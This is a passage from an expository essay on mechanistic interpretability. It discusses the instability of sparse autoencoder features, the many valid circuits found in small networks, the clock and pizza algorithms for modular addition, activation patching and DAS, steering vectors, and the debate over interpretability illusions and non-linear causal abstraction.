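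Switching off a random set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents are active less than half as often as stable ones, but the fourfold difference in number more than made up for that. Unstable latents also tended to respond to superficial properties of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents.

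Although the unstable directions differed from run to run, they tended to lie in the same part of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues concluded that the SAEs were often dividing up one region along different axes. Some overlap would occur by chance, because the unstable directions effectively occupied about 60 per cent of the dimensions, and a random subspace of that size captures 60 per cent of a vector's squared length on average. The better evidence is that a classifier they trained to recognise one run's unstable directions worked about as well on another run's. It could not have done so if each run's unstable directions lay in a different region.

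### Larger and smaller dictionaries

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They compared SAEs of 768 to 98,304 latents, all trained on GPT-2, by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measuring the effect on the reconstruction.

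Some latents from the larger SAE improved the reconstruction when added to the smaller one, so the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", which had no counterpart in an SAE with 768. In total, 657 of the 1,536 latents had no close match in the smaller SAE. Other latents made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already contained the same information, which was then counted twice. Many of these were narrower versions of one latent in the smaller SAE, but some resembled several of its latents at once. Enlarging an SAE can therefore merge features as well as split them.

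Leask and colleagues also trained an SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary to test whether they were made of simpler parts. The SAE approximated each direction using about four of its own 2,304 latents. The parts of the Albert Einstein direction included latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time. However, the parts explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so they may miss some of what a latent such as "Einstein" represents.

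The newly added latents fit Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's theory that larger dictionaries keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer features, but the merged latents are harder to reconcile with it. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives the correct dictionary, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task.

### When a sparse code is unique

Even if every run produced the same dictionary, there could be several ways to describe an activation with it. Suppose a dictionary for a two-dimensional space contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The activation (2, 1) is then

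2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

but it is also

1 × (1, 0) + 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71)

Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activation perfectly, apart from rounding.

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition that rules this out. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero without all the weights being zero. Codes with at most m active latents are unique if

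spark(D) > 2m

If two such codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2m directions equal to zero, which the condition rules out. In the example, any two directions are independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3. Codes with one active latent are therefore unique, but the condition doesn't cover codes with two.

In practice, computing the spark of a large dictionary is infeasible, and the condition assumes perfect reconstruction. Nelson and colleagues use a different condition that tolerates errors:

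(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

When δ is small, directions that occur together are nearly at right angles, so clearly different codes produce clearly different activations. The classical version has to hold for every possible combination of latents, and there are far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for the latents active in any two codes that the SAE produces. They prove that the codes are then nearly identifiable, provided that the latents also occur in sufficiently varied combinations. If two latents were always active together, for example, the data would not determine how to divide the activation between them.

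They used this theory to modify the TopK SAE, making it more stable and reducing its reconstruction error. Some of the disagreement between seeds therefore comes from particular SAE designs, and researchers can reduce it. But stability would not guarantee that an SAE had found the units the network uses, because every run could merge colour with shape, as in Smith's example.

### Many circuits in one small network

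Circuits have the same problem, and in very small networks researchers can count the rivals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, including:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

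The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. One was to run every possible circuit on its own, without the rest of the network, and keep the 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, requiring every reading to match the activations throughout. They found 45,543 readings, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The other way was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. The researchers took two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. A candidate passed if it responded correctly when they replaced its values with those from other inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm.

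The number of explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network. The table gives the median number in networks trained on simple logic gates.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Starting from circuits | Starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had only one explanation when the search started from circuits. When it started from algorithms, fewer than 2 per cent did.

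These totals probably exaggerate the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise used in training, so the test is easy for a circuit to pass. Two circuits also count as different explanations even if they differ by only one connection. But the success of both algorithms is harder to dismiss, because they take different steps.

Networks trained on more demanding tasks might have fewer possible explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, but did not fall significantly after that. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one in their experiments, and they doubt that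 an explanation should be rejected in favor of a completely different one just because it has one more node.

### The clock and the pizza

So far, one network has had many descriptions. Two networks can also give the same answers by different methods. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described two ways for a network to do modular addition. Both start by placing the numbers around a circle. On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, or 1 o'clock.

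The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. It then doubles the angle of the line from the centre to that point. The table shows this for three sums with the same answer and one sum for which the algorithm fails.

| Sum | Angle of the midpoint | Angle doubled | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 15° | 30°, or 1 o'clock | 0.97 |
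| 8 + 5 | 195° | 390°, or 1 o'clock | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 15° | 30°, or 1 o'clock | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | None | None | 0 |

The midpoints for the first three sums all lie on one line through the centre, but not all on the same side of the centre. Doubling the angle removes this difference. The last sum fails because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, but the answer there is 10, not 8.

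The clock algorithm has to multiply coordinates, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU. It can double an angle t approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

The algorithms also give different scores to each possible answer c. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

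pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Both formulas are highest for the correct answer, except when the extra factor in the pizza formula is zero. That factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. A pizza network with one circle is therefore less confident about 10 + 3 than about 8 + 5, while a clock network is equally confident about both.

Zhong and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, and others had constant attention, which gives every position the same weight. When the researchers kept only one circle in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores, and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Such a network overcomes the problem of opposite numbers by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One circle gave the right answer 32.8 per cent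 of the time, and three gave it 91.4 per cent. The complete networks of both kinds were always right, so it was impossible to tell from their answers which algorithm they used.

Other researchers dispute that there are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined hundreds of trained networks and the original clock network that Zhong and colleagues published. They grouped neurons that respond to the same circle and plotted each group's inputs together. In both kinds of network, the points formed a disc, as they would if each were the average of two points on a circle. The clock algorithm would have put them on the circle itself.

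They also derived this result from a formula for a typical neuron's input:

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′)

Here θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers, and φ and φ′ are shifts that the neuron learns. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the points form a disc. If they are independent, the points form a torus, which is the surface of a doughnut. The disc is a flattened torus. Neither case produces the clock's circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

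This is strong evidence that the two kinds of network represent the numbers in much the same way at that stage. But the differences that Zhong and colleagues measured still need an explanation. In their network with constant attention, small changes to either input had almost the same effect on the scores, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. In their network with ordinary attention, the similarity was only 0.33. So whether the networks use one algorithm or two depends partly on which differences count as differences in algorithm.

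### Two networks that draw the same skull

Networks that draw pictures provide a clearer case. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied images from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which ones should produce the next generation. A small network drew each picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. One of the pictures was a roughly symmetrical skull.

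Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same architecture and random weights, then trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical. Because the only inputs are pixel positions, the researchers could also plot each neuron's activation over every possible input as an image.

In the evolved network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons produce irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits a single concept into disconnected pieces, and entangled,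 because the pieces interfere with one another.

Noting that the left half nearly mirrors the right makes a description of either picture much shorter. This symmetry also describes how the evolved network draws the skull, but for the trained network it describes only the finished picture.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network would look as orderly as the evolved one along different axes. They plotted its main directions of variation instead of its neurons, and they changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, while the evolved network's skull continued to change in meaningful ways.

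The study demonstrates well that very different computations can produce the same behaviour, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in language models. It analyses only three pictures in depth, and people had chosen the evolved networks' ancestors over many generations. Its evidence about language models is indirect. For example, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had no single mechanism for addition.

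### Deciding which differences matter

Some of these disagreements would disappear if researchers treated certain descriptions as equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. It uses this definition to test whether two networks share an interpretation, even when the interpretation is unknown.

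The test makes variants of each of two networks, changing only parts that do not matter for the task. It then compares activations, ignoring differences that a linear transformation could remove. The score is near 0 if a network is consistently closer to its own variants than to the other network, and near 1 if it is closer to each equally often.

The researchers tried this on networks that checked whether a list contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The test can therefore detect related algorithms as well as identical ones.

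This definition is useful for comparing networks, but it doesn't resolve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found within a single network. The two algorithms for XOR are not equivalent by this definition if someone can build a network that uses only one of them. The test also requires researchers to know which parts of a network don't matter, and they usually learn this by finding a circuit. If many circuits pass the usual checks, the choice of circuit could affect the test's result.

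Another response is to accept several descriptions at once, as Dennett did with rival patterns. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, whose two standard formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. They also suggest that researchers may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control a network. Accepting several descriptions works well when they differ in level of detail, since a network could have features for both dogs and golden retrievers, but less well when they disagree about the steps. A network can run several procedures in parallel, as the pizza networks do with their circles, but then a correct description would have to include all of them.

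A more promising idea is to trust the latents that recur across SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But the training made some of its latents less typical of other runs, which suggests that the unstable directions are useful for reconstruction. Recurrence may also reflect the text more than the network, as with Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's result.

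If separately trained networks develop the same representation, that is better evidence that it is a natural solution to the task. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle of numbers as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. However, only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' successful one-layer transformers met their strict definition of a circle. The clock and pizza algorithms also both use the circle, so finding it does not show how the network adds.

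## Whether intervening on a representation settles the matter

Many researchers consider intervention a stronger test than prediction because a quantity can predict refusal without affecting it, just as a barometer can predict a storm although moving its needle by hand doesn't cause one. If the refusal researcher changes her three numbers while the model runs and it starts to refuse harmless requests, she has learned that the numbers affect refusal, which she could not have learned from successful predictions alone.

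*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in separating three questions: whether A occurs together with B, whether changing A changes B, and whether changing A would have changed B in a particular case. In the paper's example, if changing a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, that layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. But that doesn't show that the researcher has found the only mechanism for refusal, or that the effect will hold for untested jailbreaks.

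Joshi and colleagues think claims about particular cases are mostly impossible to verify without extra supervision. Unlike a doctor, who can't rerun a patient's illness without the drug, a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. It is harder to work out which concept that change affected.

### Swapping an intermediate result

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes a + b first and then adds c. She also thinks she knows which part of a layer's activation holds a + b. She runs the network on a source input, 5, 1 and 7, and saves that part. Then she runs it on a base input, 2, 3 and 4, and replaces the same part with the saved values. This is an interchange intervention, also known as activation patching. If she is right, the swap changes a + b from 5 to 6, so the network should output 6 + 4 = 10. If the part she copied holds something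 else, the output should be different.

| What the copied part holds | Expected output |
|---|---|
| a + b | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| a alone | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 |
| The final answer | 13 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9, as before |

She repeats this with many pairs of inputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the output matches her prediction. Some matches occur by chance. If a and b are random single digits, two inputs have the same a + b about 6.7 per cent of the time, so even a part that has no effect on the output will score about 6.7 per cent. If the intermediate result is yes or no, such a part can score about 50 per cent.

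Causal abstraction is the general idea behind this test. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Here τ maps the network's internal state to values of the algorithm's variables, and ω maps a change to the network to a change to the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then applying τ should give the same values as applying ω to the intervention and then running the changed algorithm.

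The part to copy need not be a set of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction v, of length one, and copies only the activation's extent along it:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

Gradient descent adjusts v until the network's outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a success with this approach. A network had to judge whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, as when the objects within each pair matched. Researchers found no groups of neurons that held the expected intermediate results, such as whether the first two objects matched, but they found these results after rotating the activation space.

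### Steering and ablation

Two simpler interventions need no source input. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation, and ablation removes whatever the activation has along it:

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (v·h)v

*ORBIT* (2026) describes steering and ablation as rotations of the activation. A small amount of steering turns the activation slightly towards the vector v, and ablation turns it until it is at right angles to v.

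Successfully steering a model along a direction shows that later layers respond to it, but not that the direction normally varies or that the model relies on it without intervention. Ablation tests this more directly, because it removes variation that ordinary inputs produce. It can even reveal that a part of the model that predicts a behaviour opposes it, as Li and colleagues found with brackets. But ablation can also produce activations that the network has never encountered.

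Another problem with steering is that many vectors can have the same effect. Suppose a classifier scores how positive a text is, and g is the direction in which the score rises fastest. For small changes, adding αv raises the score by about α(g·v), so adding anything to v that is at right angles to g makes no difference. If g is (1, 0), the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) raise the score equally, although their cosine similarity is −0.6. A space of 4,000 dimensions has 3,999 independent directions at right angles to g.

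*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument about all of a model's output scores together. Its proof doesn't establish that two vectors are equivalent on every prompt, because it uses a linear approximation and because a direction that has no effect for one prompt may have an effect for another. Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, including formality and truthfulness. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector changed the trait scores by only about 0.12 or 0.13 standard deviations on average, which is unsurprising because a random direction in thousands of dimensions hardly overlaps with any particular direction that matters.

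Their other comparison used two vectors, one derived from the average difference between contrasting prompts and the other from the main direction of variation in the activations. The two vectors had cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32, but the trait scores they produced never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Similar scores could also mean that neither vector changed the text much, so the result is convincing only for traits that both vectors clearly affect.

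Other studies suggest that there is often no single best vector. *Curveball Steering* (2026) calculated the best change for each input separately when steering a model towards accepting correction (corrigibility). The changes fell into clusters that pointed in different directions, so any single vector was a compromise. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works more reliably when the differences between contrasting training examples point the same way. How widely a vector separates positive from negative examples seems to matter less. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between this separation and how well the vector steered across 50 behaviours. A direction that makes a concept easy to read may therefore not be a good one for controlling it.

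### A direction that the network does not use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that copying values from another input along a single direction can mislead, even though copying seems safer than steering because the network produced the copied values.

Two dimensions are enough to explain why. Suppose a layer holds two numbers. The first always equals the input, x, but nothing later in the network reads it, so it is disconnected. The second is always zero on ordinary inputs, but later parts would respond if it changed, so it is dormant. A base input x gives the activation (x, 0), and a source input x′ gives (x′, 0). Copying the whole activation changes only the first number and has no effect on the output. But copying along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2, gives

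(x, 0) + ((x′ − x)/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2)

The second number is no longer zero, so the output changes. The difference between the inputs comes from the disconnected number, and the effect on the output comes from the dormant one. Copying either number alone would not have changed the output.

Makelov and colleagues added a third number that carries the input to the output. Their toy network has the hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third, so its output is x. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, copying the source's component along the diagonal of the first two numbers into the base gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing x with 5 would give the same output, but the copy left the third number, which normally carries x to the output, unchanged.

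Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences like "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". Earlier work had found that some attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this to choose the other name. The MLP between them seemed to contribute very little. They used DAS to find one direction for the position in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name was removed by copying activations along each direction. A value above 100 per cent means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

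| What they copied | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0% |
| The learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

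Unlike the residual-stream direction, the MLP direction depends heavily on a part that cannot affect the output by itself. Such disconnected directions are common in an MLP. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix that writes the MLP's output turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions has no effect on that output. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect similar illusions in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

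### Whether it is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped develop DAS, objected to the word "illusion". They argued that the examples simply show normal properties of distributed representations, since ordinary activations also vary along disconnected directions, and a direction can overlap with these and still be faithful.

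Wu and colleagues also argued that good directions can fail the test for an illusion. In the toy network, the obvious faithful direction is the third number alone, (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculated that copying with this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5, so the direction would count as an illusion under the test.

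This calculation uses the remainder at its shortened length. The formula for copying along a direction requires a vector of length one, and if we rescale the remainder to that length, the output is 5 and the faithful direction passes. But the supposedly illusory direction passes too. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction affects it, and removing the disconnected part of either candidate leaves that same direction. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, though it can be informative in a real MLP with hundreds of outputs. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy case, because rotating the hidden values swaps the roles of the two directions.

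The intervention on GPT-2 switched 4.2 per cent of answers, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find any structure. They point out that a change in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half of a preference without changing any answer. The actual effect was larger. The model normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7 per cent of this preference, which Makelov and colleagues measure in log odds, reduces the ratio to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer on its own.

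Wu and colleagues make a better criticism of a second experiment, which tested factual recall. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model repeat the source's answer, and it would probably not work for other facts.

Both sides agree that the intervention changes the network's behaviour but disagree about what that reveals. Copying the MLP's complete activations did not move the answer in the expected direction, so this MLP does not normally supply the position. The learned direction shows what the network can do when someone changes part of its state, but it is weak evidence of how the network answers ordinary questions.

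### Effects larger than the whole

In the GPT-2 results, the learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the whole residual stream that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) found that this is common and explained why.

Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and w the direction in which the output rises fastest. For small changes, copying along a direction d of length one has the effect

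(d·w)(d·Δ)

while copying everything has the effect w·Δ. If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), copying everything has no effect, but copying along the diagonal has an effect of 0.5. This is the patching illusion again. If w = (1, 1), copying everything has an effect of 1, while the direction halfway between w and Δ gives 1.207. The direction at right angles to it gives −0.207, which brings the total back to 1. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest of the activation pushes the output back.

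DAS usually trains its direction to make the expected answer as probable as possible, so it favors directions with larger effects. In experiments covering fourteen models, intervening on the trained direction just before the output had a larger effect than copying the whole activation on almost all tasks. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole activation. Deeper inside the models, ordinary DAS also had effects at places where copying the whole activation had no detectable effect.

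They recommend always reporting the effect of copying the whole activation, because that involves no training. This is a good safeguard against inflated results, but a direction whose effect matches that of the whole activation may still be the wrong one. In the example with w = (1, 1), the direction of the actual change, (1, 0), and the direction of w both have an effect of exactly 1.

### Any network, any algorithm

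DAS can only rotate the activation space. But networks may store some things along circles and curves, so researchers might want more flexible maps between activations and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on the maps, the test becomes empty. Any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, at least for interventions that copy values from other runs. The proof makes five assumptions:

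- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

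Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, though they accept that some can fail.

The network that adds three numbers illustrates how the proof works. Since every input has its own activation, a sufficiently complicated map can recognise the input 2, 3, 4 from the activation alone. It can then calculate 2 + 3 itself, so the network never has to compute a + b. The map puts the 5 in one coordinate and keeps the remaining information in the others. When a researcher replaces the 5 with a 6, the map converts the result back into an activation that makes the network output 10. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The proof builds these maps one layer at a time and ensures that each layer still carries the information the next map needs.

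The theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps made of reversible neural networks and compared them with rotations. On the task of comparing two pairs, rotations worked well in the early layers of a small MLP and much worse in the third, which would suggest that the intermediate results become harder to find there. But the more flexible maps were nearly perfectly accurate in every layer. The most flexible one also scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

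They also tested Pythia language models on the task of choosing between two names. The algorithm works out the order of the names, then uses it to pick one. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly from the start. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can already do the task.

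The method fails a negative control because it also finds algorithms in an untrained network. But it does not find every algorithm everywhere. Accuracy for one proposed algorithm for comparing pairs stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their maps. More importantly, the maps for the name task worked on new sentences but failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training.

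### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and argue that implementing an algorithm is a weaker property than people assume. They discuss a logic circuit that reaches its answer in one step but, after a suitable translation, counts as taking two. The same can happen with addition. Suppose a device has one cell that holds a + b but is never read, and another that adds a, b and c directly and sends the total to the output. We can describe the device's state with two variables, a + b and the total minus (a + b). The second variable equals c, so under this description the device seems to compute the total by adding c to a + b.

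Setting a + b to 6 in this description means writing 6 in the unread cell and also making the other cell compute 6 + c. The output is then 10, as the two-step algorithm predicts. The algorithm's predictions are also correct for every other value of a + b, and the translated interventions give perfect control. Geiger and colleagues are willing to call this implementation. They doubt that anyone could reasonably demand more if the only aim is to account for a fixed set of inputs and outputs in one device.

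Researchers usually also want to predict, from a small sample of a network's behaviour, what it will do with other inputs or after further training. Geiger and colleagues compare this to a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes shows the same relation as a pair of faces. If the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, we would expect the same method to work with arrows that point up or down. An explanation in terms of an algorithm is useful because it supports such predictions, but it can do so only if the map picks out parts that the system uses for new inputs. The maps that failed on new names don't pick out such parts. Huang and colleagues' results are more encouraging, because variables located with linear maps did help to predict how a model would handle a change of currency.

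This answers the theorem convincingly, but it makes explanation a matter of degree. A map might generalise to new names but fail on a new language. Geiger and colleagues accept that a good explanation depends on what its users want to know.

Joshi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the theory of causal inference. Because several explanations usually fit the results of the same interventions, they recommend stating which quantity a study measures, which interventions it allows and which explanations remain possible. These details make clear which new cases would test a map, though they don't make it generalise.

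### Whether compression decides after all

If allowing any map makes the test uninformative, an obvious remedy is to prefer simple maps. This would return to the idea of a short description, now counting the map's length in the total. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, and one proposal was to measure a probe's description length. Sutter and colleagues say the debate over probes was never resolved.

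Counting bits rules out the maps in the theorem only when the range of inputs is wide enough. A direction like one of the refusal researcher's takes 32,000 bits. With three single digits there are only 1,000 possible inputs, and a table of a + b for each takes about 4,250 bits, not counting what it takes to recognise the inputs, so the table is shorter than the direction. If the three numbers range from 0 to 99, there are a million inputs and the table takes about 7.6 million bits, far more than the direction.

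Simple maps can also be wrong. The patching illusion needs only one direction, which is about as simple as a map can be. The adding network is another example. Suppose it holds a, b and c as three separate numbers and adds them in a single step. Copying along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from 5, 1, 7 into 2, 3, 4 gives 2.5, 3.5, 4, and the network outputs 10, which is 5 + 1 + 4. This works for every pair of inputs, so the claim that the network computes a + b first has an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent. The claims that it starts with b + c or with a + c do equally well, using directions of the same length, so neither accuracy nor simplicity can show that all three claims are false.

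A complicated map can also be correct. Geiger and colleagues know of no intermediate variable that a pretrained language model stores non-linearly, but they cite small recurrent networks that do store symbols this way. A strict preference for linear maps would miss such cases.

Compression is therefore necessary as a limit on the map, but it can't settle the matter alone. As with other short descriptions, a simple map's success on a sample is better evidence that it will succeed elsewhere, and this is the main value of compression. Researchers can also test that directly by fixing the map and then predicting the results of interventions on different kinds of input, and they can run the same procedure on an untrained network. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the maps needed to align the largest Pythia model became simpler as training progressed, and the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly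 in step with the model's performance. This change during training is better evidence of learned structure than a high score on the finished model, because a map that did all the computation itself could score well even if the network had learned nothing.
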